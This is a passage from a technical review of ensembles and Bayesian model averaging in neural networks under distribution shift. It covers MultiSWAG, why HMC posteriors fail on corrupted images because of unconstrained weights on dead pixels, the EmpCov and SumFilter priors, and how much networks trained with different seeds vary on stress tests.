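| Chance of a correct label, one network | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of a correct label, five networks | 32% | 99% |
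| Chance of a correct label, 25 networks | 15% | over 99.9% |

Averaging brings the prediction closer to the mean over all runs. This always reduces the expected squared error, but it improves accuracy only if the mean is on the right side of one half. Under the first procedure the mean is on the wrong side, so each extra pair of members makes a wrong label more likely. Training a single network gives a 40% chance of getting a good one, but averaging 25 networks removes most of that chance.

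The second procedure also produces some bad networks, but in this case averaging almost eliminates the risk of depending on one. Both procedures are underspecified, and a modest amount of ordinary validation data could not distinguish the two. So the case against averaging depends on how common bad tied models are and whether they make the same mistakes, not just on whether they exist.

### Which shifts raise which error

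Ramé and colleagues connect the terms to two kinds of distribution shift. In a diversity shift, the mix of inputs changes, for example when a hospital buys a new camera. In a correlation shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so the same input has a different correct label.

They first look at the bias. Assume that the mean prediction is nearly correct on the kinds of input that occur in training, which is reasonable for a large network with plenty of representative data. Let $f_P(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$ under the training distribution and $f_Q(x)$ the correct answer under the new one. Up to a small remainder, the expected squared bias on $Q$ is then the sum of two integrals:

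$$\int_{\text{seen}} \big(f_Q(x) - f_P(x)\big)^2\, Q(x)\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{unseen}} \big(f_Q(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2\, Q(x)\,dx$$

The first part covers inputs that can occur in training and measures correlation shift. If the right answer for such an input has changed, well-trained members all give the old answer, so averaging them cannot correct the error. The second part covers inputs that never occur in training, where nothing ensures that the mean prediction is right. Ramé and colleagues call this part support mismatch and suggest that pre-training on a broad task can reduce it, because inputs that look new as raw pixels may have familiar features.

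For the variance, they use a simplified model of a very wide network, in which a function $K(x, x')$ describes how similar two inputs are to the network. They also assume that the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ barely resemble each other and that $K(x_i, x_i)$ has the same value $\lambda$ for all of them. Under these assumptions the variance of the prediction at a new input is approximately

$$\text{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x, x_i)^2$$

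Each training input that resembles $x$ lowers the variance at $x$. Let $\lambda$ and $K(x,x)$ both be 1. If a photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two training photographs and 0 to the rest, the variance is $1 - 0.36 - 0.25 = 0.39$. If the similarities are only 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.95. The further new inputs are from the training data, the less those data determine the predictions, and the more variance averaging can remove.

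From this, Ramé and colleagues conclude that averaging works against diversity shift and fails against correlation shift. The sheep and camels example shows that the first claim needs a qualification. A sheep on sand is a sheep in both distributions, so the correct label for the complete image stays the same and only the mix of images changes, which is a diversity shift. Yet under the first training procedure in the table, most of the squared error is bias, because the mean prediction is wrong on images that the training data did not contain. This bias appears in the decomposition as support mismatch. Averaging therefore works against a diversity shift only to the extent that the procedure's mean prediction is good on the new inputs.

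An engineer can do little about the shift itself, so Ramé and colleagues concentrate on the covariance. They tested this on OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth, artistic images. A single network reached 62.9% accuracy. Averaging the weights of snapshots from one training run gave 65.0%, and averaging the weights from 20 separate runs gave 67.3%. Using 60 runs gave 67.7%, or 69.1% when the runs also used three different training objectives. These results come from averaging weights, but averaging predictions scored only slightly lower in their comparison on the same images.

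### Evidence from two kinds of benchmark

OfficeHome is one of five real-world image collections in DomainBed, a benchmark where researchers train models on several sources of images and test them on one they left out. According to earlier work that Ramé and colleagues cite, diversity shift dominates in all five. Ramé and colleagues averaged the predictions of 20 networks and compared the result with the single network that had the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training sources. Averaging improved accuracy on every collection, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and raised the mean over the five from 64.6% to 67.1%.

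This comparison is more demanding than one with a typical member, because the single network is the one an engineer with only ordinary validation data would choose. But it does not refute D'Amour and colleagues, whose argument is about choosing a model using knowledge of the requirement. The advantage also varies. When Ramé and colleagues initialized the final layer differently, the gain on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps, fell to 0.4 points. At one of its four camera locations, the single network scored 59.9% and the average scored 55.6%, although the single network's score there was uncertain by about four points.

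ColoredMNIST, a two-class task with coloured handwritten digits, gives the opposite result. In the hardest version, colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data, so a network that used only colour would score 10% on the test. Ramé and colleagues report the following test accuracies, first for models chosen with data from the training sources and then for models chosen with data from the test distribution.

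| | Chosen with training-source data | Chosen with test-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Average of 20 ordinary networks | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 58.5% |
| Fishr | 10.1% | 58.9% |

The average scores almost exactly what a network using only colour would, so nearly all its members seem to have relied on colour. A well-chosen single network did about twice as well, which is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' argument, but its score of 21.5% is still far worse than guessing. Choosing among ordinary networks therefore did not solve the problem either. ColoredMNIST looks largely like a structural failure, which the 2022 journal version of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* also distinguishes from underspecification.

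IRM and Fishr are training methods that favour cues whose relation to the label is stable across the training sources. They did much better than ordinary training, but only when data from the test distribution was used to select the model. With ordinary validation, they scored about 10%, as ordinary training did. Even when a training procedure can produce a much better model, accuracy on held-out data that resembles the training data may not identify it.

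### What a better choice requires

Averaging also has theorems in its favour. In *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, Le and Clarke study six ways of combining models, including Bayesian model averaging, random forests and stacking, which fits the members' weights to data. For each, they identify conditions under which the combination predicts at least as well as any of its components in the limit of unlimited data. They concentrate on regression, where the prediction is a number.

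This is consistent with the claim that an average need not beat its best member, because it holds only under certain conditions. More familiar data do not show how models behave on unfamiliar data. If every sheep in the training set stands on grass, a million more such photographs will not reveal which networks rely on the grass. Stacking has the same limitation, because it can reduce a member's weight only if the data it uses expose that member's mistakes. If those data included some reversed photographs, stacking could put nearly all the weight on the shape networks. That would come close to selecting a model, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend.

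*Predicting Is Not Understanding* describes a method that trains several models under a constraint that forces them to rely on different features, most of which standard training misses. Combining the best set of these features produced a predictor that did better on shifted data. This supports combining models under shift, but the gain depended on finding new features and choosing among them, so the result is not evidence that an equal-weight average of ordinary networks would do as well. The paper also concludes that accuracy on familiar data cannot guide the choice of a model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions. In the sheep and camel example, an engineer who knows only the five networks' accuracy on familiar data is choosing among them at random, with a 40% chance of picking one that relies on shape.

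## How does a Bayesian average differ from a deep ensemble, and when is it worse than one network?

Unlike a deep ensemble, a Bayesian model average includes many weight settings that ordinary training would never return, because regularisation pushes unneeded weights towards zero. These extra settings do no harm on familiar data and often help. On corrupted images, though, they can make a Bayesian average much less accurate than a single ordinary network.

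### The case for treating an ensemble as a Bayesian average

Wilson and Izmailov treat a single trained network as a one-point approximation to the posterior. An ensemble of five networks uses five points, which should usually come closer to the Bayesian average.

How well a few networks approximate the Bayesian average depends on where their weights lie. The weight settings with low loss form separate regions, called basins, and separate training runs usually end in different ones. Fort and colleagues found that networks from separate runs disagree much more than networks from the same run, so a second network from the same basin adds little to the average. Most methods that researchers called Bayesian at the time fitted a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, inside a single basin. Wilson and Izmailov therefore argue that a deep ensemble can approximate the Bayesian average better than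 those methods do.

They tested this on a regression problem small enough to compute the Bayesian average almost exactly, using 200 long sampling runs. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to this average, including in the gaps between clusters of data, where it was suitably uncertain. Variational inference, a standard single-basin method, was far too confident in those gaps. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly brought its predictions closer to the Bayesian average, but drawing more samples from variational inference made almost no difference.

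### MultiSWAG

If a deep ensemble covers several basins with one point each, an obvious improvement is to cover each basin more fully. Wilson and Izmailov do this by combining deep ensembles with an existing method called SWAG. SWAG continues a training run at a constant learning rate and records the weights as they move around the basin. It then fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\Big(w_{\text{SWA}},\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big)\Big)$$

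The centre $w_{\text{SWA}}$ is the mean of the recorded weights. $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the variance of each weight separately, and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$ describes how weights vary together over the last few recordings. MultiSWAG repeats this for several independent runs, draws 20 networks from each Gaussian and averages all their predictions. Training takes about as long as for a deep ensemble with the same number of runs, but prediction takes more compute, since five runs produce 100 networks. MultiSWA keeps only the centre of each Gaussian, so it predicts with one network per run.

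Wilson and Izmailov compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. On blurred images, both new methods had lower log loss than a deep ensemble when using only a few runs. Under severe blur, MultiSWAG's log loss remained much lower even with many runs. The trends were similar for other corruptions.

MultiSWAG also removed double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets wider. Wilson and Izmailov produced the effect in image classifiers trained on data with 20% of the labels shuffled. SWAG in a single basin reduced the rise in error, and averaging over several basins eliminated it. This supports their view that a flexible model is safe to use as long as one averages over the many ways it can fit the data.

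### Where the approximation falls short

A deep ensemble differs from the posterior in two ways. Written as a distribution over weights, it is

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(w - \hat{w}_m)$$

where $\delta(w - \hat{w}_m)$ puts all its probability on the single point $\hat{w}_m$. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, and *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) both describe ensembles in this form. Every point is a local optimum, so the distribution leaves out the rest of each basin. And every point has the same weight, $1/M$, however much posterior probability its basin contains.

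Adding members does not correct either problem. Suppose one basin contains 90% of the posterior probability and another contains 10%, but training from a random start is equally likely to end in either. A very large ensemble will weight the two basins equally. For this reason, McAfee and Barnes, citing earlier theoretical work, say that deep ensembles do not converge to the posterior as they grow and are not Bayesian in the classical sense. They add that ensemble methods proven to converge have not outperformed plain deep ensembles.

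Loaiza-Ganem (2025) replies in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a different prior. This prior consists only of point masses, and training learns it implicitly from the data. Learning a prior from the data is called empirical Bayes. The argument gives ensembles a Bayesian justification, but only by dropping the usual requirement to choose the prior before seeing the data. An ensemble still doesn't give the average under a prior chosen in advance, such as a Gaussian.

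### Averaging when no single model is true

Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the candidate models is true, as Thomas Minka pointed out in a 2000 note that Wilson and Izmailov discuss. It averages only because the data have not yet shown which one. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a single model, even if a combination of several would predict better.

For example, suppose a label is positive half the time, at random. One model always gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and the other always gives it 0.1. Their equal average, 0.5, is right. Now suppose 55 of the first 100 labels are positive. Each positive label multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 9, and each negative label divides them by 9, so the odds become $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. The Bayesian average therefore predicts 0.9. Its expected log loss on future labels is 1.20,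 compared with 0.69 for the equal average.

Wilson and Izmailov answer that deep ensembles concentrate too, because their members are retrained copies of the same network and will increasingly agree as the data increase. They also think that concentration is often desirable for a neural network, which can represent so many functions that one is probably close to the truth. In the example, adding a third model that always predicts 0.5 would solve the problem, because the posterior would come to favour that model.

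This defence is reasonable on familiar data but weaker under distribution shift, where more training data may not help.

### Posterior odds among tied models

One might expect tied models to have nearly equal posterior weight, but they can differ enormously. Write Bayes' rule for two settings of the weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and divide one equation by the other. The probability of the data, $p(\mathcal{D})$, appears in both and cancels:

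$$\frac{p(w_1 \mid \mathcal{D})}{p(w_2 \mid \mathcal{D})} = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w_1)}{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w_2)} \times \frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)}$$

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. If $L(w)$ is the mean log loss on $n$ training examples, then $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = e^{-nL(w)}$, and the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w_1)}{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w_2)} = e^{\,n\,(L(w_2) - L(w_1))}$$

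Suppose the first network's training loss is lower by 0.001 nats per example (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Over 50,000 examples the difference adds up to 50 nats, so the likelihood ratio is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. If the two networks have equal prior probability, the second has practically no influence on the average.

Validation could easily miss a difference this small. If the two networks' log losses on a single image typically differ by 0.2, the difference between their mean losses on 50,000 held-out images has a standard error of about 0.0009. An engineer would therefore call the networks tied on validation, even though the posterior strongly favours one of them.

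The prior can have an equally large effect. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\alpha$, the prior odds are

$$\frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)} = \exp\left(\frac{\lVert w_2\rVert^2 - \lVert w_1\rVert^2}{2\alpha^2}\right)$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and this sum is 1 lower for the second network, the prior favours that network by $e^{50}$ and exactly cancels the likelihood ratio.

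These odds compare two points, but the integral sums probability over whole regions. A basin with a slightly higher loss can contain more posterior probability if it is larger. If one basin is 1% wider than another in each of 5,000 directions, its volume is greater by a factor of $1.01^{5000}$, which is again about $e^{50}$. So weighting each ensemble member by its training loss doesn't produce a proper Bayesian average. We would also need the size of each member's basin, which is much harder to measure.

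The posterior need not favour the models that do well on a stress test. In the example of sheep and camels, a network that relies on the background might have a slightly lower or higher training loss than one that relies on shape. The posterior could put most of its weight on either network, for reasons unrelated to how they classify photographs of sheep on sand.

If two models make identical predictions on all the training data, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior alone sets their relative weights, as it did for the two explanations of the epidemic. Similarly, a neural network has many directions in weight space along which the training data provide no information. In those directions, a Bayesian average and a trained network can behave very differently.

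### A nearly exact average on corrupted images

For years nobody could check what the exact Bayesian average would do for a realistic network. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) closely approximated it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method that, if run for long enough, visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step requires a pass through the entire training set, so the researchers divided the work among 512 specialised processors. According to Jordahn and colleagues, some runs took more than 60 million passes through the data.

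One of the networks was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, its Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. A person could still easily recognise the objects in the most heavily pixelated images, but the Bayesian average was 44% accurate on them, compared with 69% for the MAP solution.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, set out to explain this result. ("Covariate shift" means that the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same.) They used smaller networks, for which HMC is cheaper, and compared the Bayesian average with a MAP solution and an ensemble of ten MAP solutions. For a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they report these accuracies:

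| Test images | MAP solution | Bayesian average (HMC) | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

HMC, variational inference and the MAP solution are almost equally accurate on ordinary digits. HMC approximates the posterior most closely, but it is less accurate than the MAP solution on five of the six corruptions. Variational inference, a cruder approximation, is more accurate than HMC on all six.

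Some gaps were even larger for a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. With one common prior, its Bayesian average did no better than guessing on digits with added fog or changed brightness, while the deep ensemble was more than 90% accurate. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian averages were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than either the ensemble or the MAP solution.

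The Bayesian average did beat the MAP solution, though not the ensemble, when Izmailov and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a different collection of photographs of similar objects. The average was most vulnerable to noise.

### Pixels that are always black

Izmailov and colleagues trace much of the problem to weights that have no effect during training. The digits in MNIST are in the middle of the picture, so some pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Consider one unit in the first layer of a fully connected network. Its output is

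$$z = \phi\Big(\sum_i x_i w_i + b\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is the weight on that pixel, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $\phi$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose that pixel $k$ is always black. The product $x_k w_k$ is then zero in every training image, whatever the value of $w_k$, so the likelihood does not depend on $w_k$. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights, which we can write as $w_{-k}$, the posterior splits into two factors:

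$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w_{-k})\,p(w_{-k})}{p(\mathcal{D})} \times p(w_k)$$

The posterior for $w_k$ is the same as its prior. With a Gaussian prior, each network in the Bayesian average has a random value for this weight, and more training images of the same kind will not change that. The MAP solution instead takes the value with the highest prior density, which is zero.

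When noise is added to a test image, the edge pixels are no longer black. The MAP solution multiplies them by zero, so they have no effect, but a network drawn from the posterior multiplies them by random numbers. If 100 of these pixels have a value of 1 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, their combined contribution to the unit is a random number with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, which may be as large as the contribution from the digit itself.

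In a model that is linear in its weights, averaging cancels these random contributions because they are as often negative as positive, so the mean prediction is the same as that of the MAP solution. A ReLU unit prevents this cancellation. If the digit contributes exactly zero to the unit, the unit outputs zero in the MAP solution. In the Bayesian average, it outputs zero in half the networks and a positive value in the other half, so its mean output is about 0.4. The next layer receives similar errors from every unit.

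A bright enough edge pixel can determine the predicted label. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, when that happens the class each sampled network chooses depends only on that network's random weights and not on the digit.

A deep ensemble avoids the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution, with weights close to zero on the dead pixels. Including only local optima makes an ensemble a worse approximation to the posterior, but more robust here. SWAG benefits in a similar way because it records weights late in training, when regularisation has already shrunk the unneeded ones.

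This protection depends on how the members are trained. Without regularisation, the weights on dead pixels stay at their random starting values. Izmailov and colleagues found that unregularised training remained competitive because these values are usually small. When they used larger starting weights, accuracy fell on most corruptions. An ensemble of such networks would have much the same weakness as the Bayesian average.

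### Dependencies among inputs

Dead pixels are the simplest case and are easy to find and remove, but the same thing happens whenever a linear combination of the inputs is constant throughout the training data.

Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. Their contribution to a unit is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, which we can rewrite as

$$\frac{(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2)}{2} + \frac{(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2)}{2}$$

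In training, $x_1 - x_2$ is always zero, so the data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If the data require a sum of 0.2, the MAP solution sets both weights to 0.1, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. A network drawn from the posterior might have weights of 0.2 and 0. The two networks give the same output when the pixels match, but different outputs when noise changes only one pixel.

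In general, suppose that every training input satisfies $\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$ for some constants, scaled so that the squares of all the constants, including $c_0$, add up to 1. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, with independent Gaussian priors of variance $\alpha^2$ on the weights and biases of the first layer,

$$\sum_i c_i w_i - c_0 b \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$$

under the posterior, exactly as it was under the prior. The MAP solution sets this combination to zero. A dead pixel is the case in which one $c_i$ is 1 and all the other constants are zero.

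They checked the result by looking at the directions in which MNIST images vary most and least. Along the directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights had nearly the same distribution as the prior, and the MAP weights were close to zero. When they added noise to the test images along the 50 directions with the least variation, the Bayesian average performed much worse, while the MAP solution was hardly affected. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

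A convolutional network applies each filter to every part of the image, so a dead pixel at the edge causes no particular difficulty. The dependencies that matter are within the small patches that a filter covers. Moving a digit sideways barely changes these patches, and a convolutional Bayesian average performed well on shifted digits, but noise breaks the dependencies in every patch.

Very small training sets create accidental dependencies, and the Bayesian average can then be less accurate than the MAP solution even without a distribution shift. Izmailov and colleagues trained the fully connected network on 50 MNIST digits and got 53.4% accuracy from the Bayesian average and 66.4% from the MAP solution. With 100 digits, the figures were 65.4% and 74.3%. With 1,000, both methods reached about 90%. These results count against the usual advice that Bayesian methods are most valuable when data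 are scarce.

### Two priors that repair part of the damage

Since the prior determines the weights in these directions, changing the prior can fix them. Izmailov and colleagues propose one called EmpCov, for "empirical covariance". They first centre the inputs so that each has a mean of zero, then calculate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the training inputs vary together. The prior for the first layer is

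$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale, $\epsilon$ is a small positive number and $I$ is the identity matrix. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the weights have a prior variance of $\alpha\sigma^2 + \epsilon$. If the inputs never vary in that direction, this is just $\epsilon$, so even random draws stay close to zero. In the example of two identical pixels, the prior keeps the difference between their weights small and leaves their sum free. It uses the training images but not their labels.

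For the convolutional network on MNIST, the EmpCov prior raised the Bayesian average's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. Under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 96.5%. The prior did not help much with fog or brightness. For the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the prior improved results more widely and made the Bayesian average competitive with a deep ensemble.

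Fog and brightness need a different remedy because they raise the average value of the pixels. If a corruption adds a constant $c$ to every pixel, the output of a filter changes by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. When this product is negative and large, the ReLU function turns the filter's whole output to zero and the network loses the information. Izmailov and colleagues therefore add a term to the prior, which they call SumFilter, that favours filters whose weights add up to nearly zero:

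$$p(w) \propto \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \alpha^2 I) \times \text{Laplace}\Big(\sum_{\text{filter}} w \;\Big|\; 0, \gamma^2\Big)$$

The Laplace distribution peaks sharply at zero, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the prior favours sums near zero. With this prior, the convolutional Bayesian average matched or beat the MAP solution on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and edges-only images. But it did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, where EmpCov had helped most.

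Each prior remedies one kind of damage, so choosing a prior, like stating a requirement, means anticipating the damage. General-purpose alternatives did worse. Izmailov and colleagues tried several standard priors with different shapes and scales, and none closed the gap with the MAP solution across all corruptions. They also tried a "cold" posterior, which raises the posterior density to a power greater than 1 and so concentrates it around its peaks. This helped with some kinds of noise but worsened results on brightness and stripes, and it did not improve results significantly on average.

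EmpCov also assumes that the directions in which the inputs vary most are the useful ones. If people wrote digits on varied patterned wallpaper, most of the variation would come from the wallpaper, and the prior would let the weights for the wallpaper vary more than those for the digits. Something similar happened when Izmailov and colleagues added ten label-revealing pixels to the training images and removed them from the test images. With a fully connected network, EmpCov reduced the Bayesian average's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%.

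### How far the result extends

HMC may not have sampled the posterior thoroughly enough to be called "nearly exact". *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared three separate HMC runs for the ResNet-20. On some corruptions their accuracy differed by up to 8%, and one run was less robust than the other two on every corruption. Runs that had fully explored the posterior would have given nearly the same results, so the size of the Bayesian average's disadvantage is uncertain. But 8% is much less than the 25-point gap on pixelated images. Better sampling also would not remove the problem with dead pixels, because that proof concerns the true posterior.

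Most practical Bayesian methods stay much closer to a trained network than HMC does. Jordahn and colleagues asked whether adding such a method to each member of a deep ensemble improves it, as MultiSWAG is meant to do. They trained each network 30 times, on two image collections, a set of film reviews and a set of molecules. Around each solution they then fitted one of three local distributions: SWAG, a Gaussian over the weights of the last layer only, and a more flexible version of that Gaussian. They ranked the methods by the log of the probability given to the correct answer, with 1 as the best rank and 5 as the worst:

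| Method applied to each member | 1 member | 5 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain deep ensemble) | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Gaussian over the last layer | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Flexible version of that Gaussian | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

For a single network, SWAG was clearly the best method, and leaving the network unmodified was the worst. Among ensembles of 20 networks, the plain one had the best average rank. A likely reason is that a single network is too confident, and either a local distribution or an ensemble can correct this. Combining the two may spread the predictions too widely.

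On unfamiliar data, the ensembles with local distributions did slightly better than plain ones, but they often did worse on familiar data. The unfamiliar data for the image classifiers showed different kinds of object from those in training, such as house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles, so the classifiers had no correct label to give. Those tests can show whether a model becomes suitably uncertain, but not whether it still recognises a familiar object in unusual surroundings, such as a camel away from the desert.

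Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, measured accuracy under natural shifts. Their networks classify each four-second window of electrical recordings from rodents as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The researchers trained two network designs on ordinary mice from one source, then tested them on similar mice and on five unfamiliar groups, which included mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories and rats. The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each sleep stage and then averages over the stages. A perfect score is 100.

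| Method | U-Sleep, familiar mice | U-Sleep, unfamiliar groups | CNN-GRU, familiar mice | CNN-GRU, unfamiliar groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MAP solution | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 91.8 | 78.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 | 82.2 | 91.9 | 77.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

Averaging over ten runs added at most about two points on familiar mice. On the unfamiliar groups, it added about six points for U-Sleep, a design adapted from human sleep scoring, and between 0.6 and 2.6 points for CNN-GRU. The deep ensemble also gave the best probabilities on the unfamiliar groups for both designs. MultiSWAG ranked best when Sørensen and colleagues combined the rankings for familiar and unfamiliar data, but it did not consistently beat the ensemble. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over separate runs, while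 sampling around each run seems to add less, and less reliably.

These results don't contradict the HMC experiments. Most of the methods in the study start from a MAP solution and stay near it, so they probably keep its small weights in the directions that training leaves undetermined. The recordings may also contain fewer such directions than images of digits do. The evidence is also limited because four of the five unfamiliar groups had only four to eight recordings each, and several things changed at once between groups.

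The study also included Spindle, an older sleep-scoring method that combines a convolutional network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. It had the lowest macro F1 on familiar mice, at 89.2. On the unfamiliar groups it scored 79.6, almost the same as the CNN-GRU ensemble of ten, but its probabilities were much less reliable.

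## What have ensembles gained on corrupted and shifted data?

On corrupted or shifted images, an ensemble is usually a little more accurate than a typical member, and its log loss is often much lower. But using only the best member can work better than the ensemble, if that member can be identified, and a single larger network can often match the ensemble.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

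The experiment with fifty ResNet-50 networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* shows how much equally accurate models can differ on corrupted and shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pre-trained on about 300 million other photographs. These copies shared their pre-training and differed only in the randomness of the last stage, which adapts the network to ImageNet. The table gives each group's mean accuracy and its spread (the standard deviation between networks, in percentage points).

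| Test images | ResNet-50 mean | ResNet-50 spread | BiT mean | BiT spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.11 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy among the fifty ResNet-50 networks is 0.11 points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones, about 22 times as large. The spread on ordinary images may be mostly sampling noise. Two of these networks give different labels to about 16% of the ordinary images, so the difference between their measured accuracies on 50,000 images has a standard error of up to 0.18 points. A spread of 0.11 points means that two networks typically differ by about 0.16 points, so all fifty could have the same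 true accuracy. Sampling noise of this size cannot explain the spread on pixelated images.

Pre-training raised accuracy on every test, but it did not consistently reduce the spread across seeds. The spread fell by two thirds on pixelated images and more than doubled on altered contrast. All the BiT networks started from the same pre-trained weights, so the table excludes any variation that repeating the pre-training would have added.

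ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, against varied backgrounds and from odd angles. Changing the seed hardly affected a network's accuracy on ObjectNet, but it changed many of the individual labels. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different labels to about 51% of the photographs. For two BiT networks the figure was about 25%, compared with 6% on ordinary ImageNet.

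Some of this disagreement follows from the higher error rate, so Theisen and colleagues' disagreement-error ratio divides disagreement by the error rate. For the ResNet-50 networks, the ratio is about 0.66 on ordinary images (16% disagreement divided by a 24.1% error rate) and 0.69 on ObjectNet. For BiT, it rises from 0.46 to 0.53. Relative to their error rates, the networks disagree only slightly more on ObjectNet, so there is little reason to expect averaging to remove a much larger share of the errors there.

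### Averaging fifty networks or choosing one

In an appendix, D'Amour and colleagues averaged the predictions of groups of these networks and compared the result with the best single network. Larger groups did better on both ordinary ImageNet and the stress tests. But the more the networks varied on a test, the more of them had to be averaged to beat the best one. On pixelated images, even averaging all fifty did not beat it.

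The best network here seems to mean the one with the highest score on the stress test itself, which is a very demanding standard. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With the spreads in the table, the best network should therefore lead the average network by the following margins:

| Test images | Expected lead of the best of 50 ResNet-50 networks |
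|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.25 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.5 points |
| Changed brightness | 0.7 points |
| Motion blur | 1.6 points |
| Altered contrast | 1.8 points |
| Pixelated | 5.4 points |

An ensemble that gains one point on every test would beat the best network on the first three and lose to it on the others. The spread in accuracy among the networks therefore largely explains the pattern in the appendix, even if averaging works no worse on pixelated images. By this estimate, the best network classifies about 25% of the pixelated images correctly. The ensemble of fifty could have gained several points over a typical member and still have lost to the best network.

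Choosing and scoring the network on the same images can exaggerate its lead, but only slightly here, because with 50,000 pixelated images the measured accuracy of one network has a standard error of less than 0.2 points. If someone had chosen the network on half of the images and scored it on the other half, it would have kept nearly all of its lead, so the best network really is better at recognising pixelated images.

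The harder problem is finding it without labelled pixelated images. Suppose an engineer chooses the network with the highest score on some other test, and let $r$ be the correlation, across the fifty networks, between that score and accuracy on pixelated images. If the two are jointly normal, the chosen network's expected lead on pixelated images is

$$r \times 2.25 \times 2.4 \approx 5.4\,r \text{ points}$$

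If averaging gains 3 points, choosing a single model is better only when $r$ exceeds about 0.56. Validation accuracy is unlikely to reach that, because the differences between models may be mostly noise. Accuracy on another corruption may not help much either, since D'Amour and Heller reported that good results on one type of corruption did not reliably predict good results on another.

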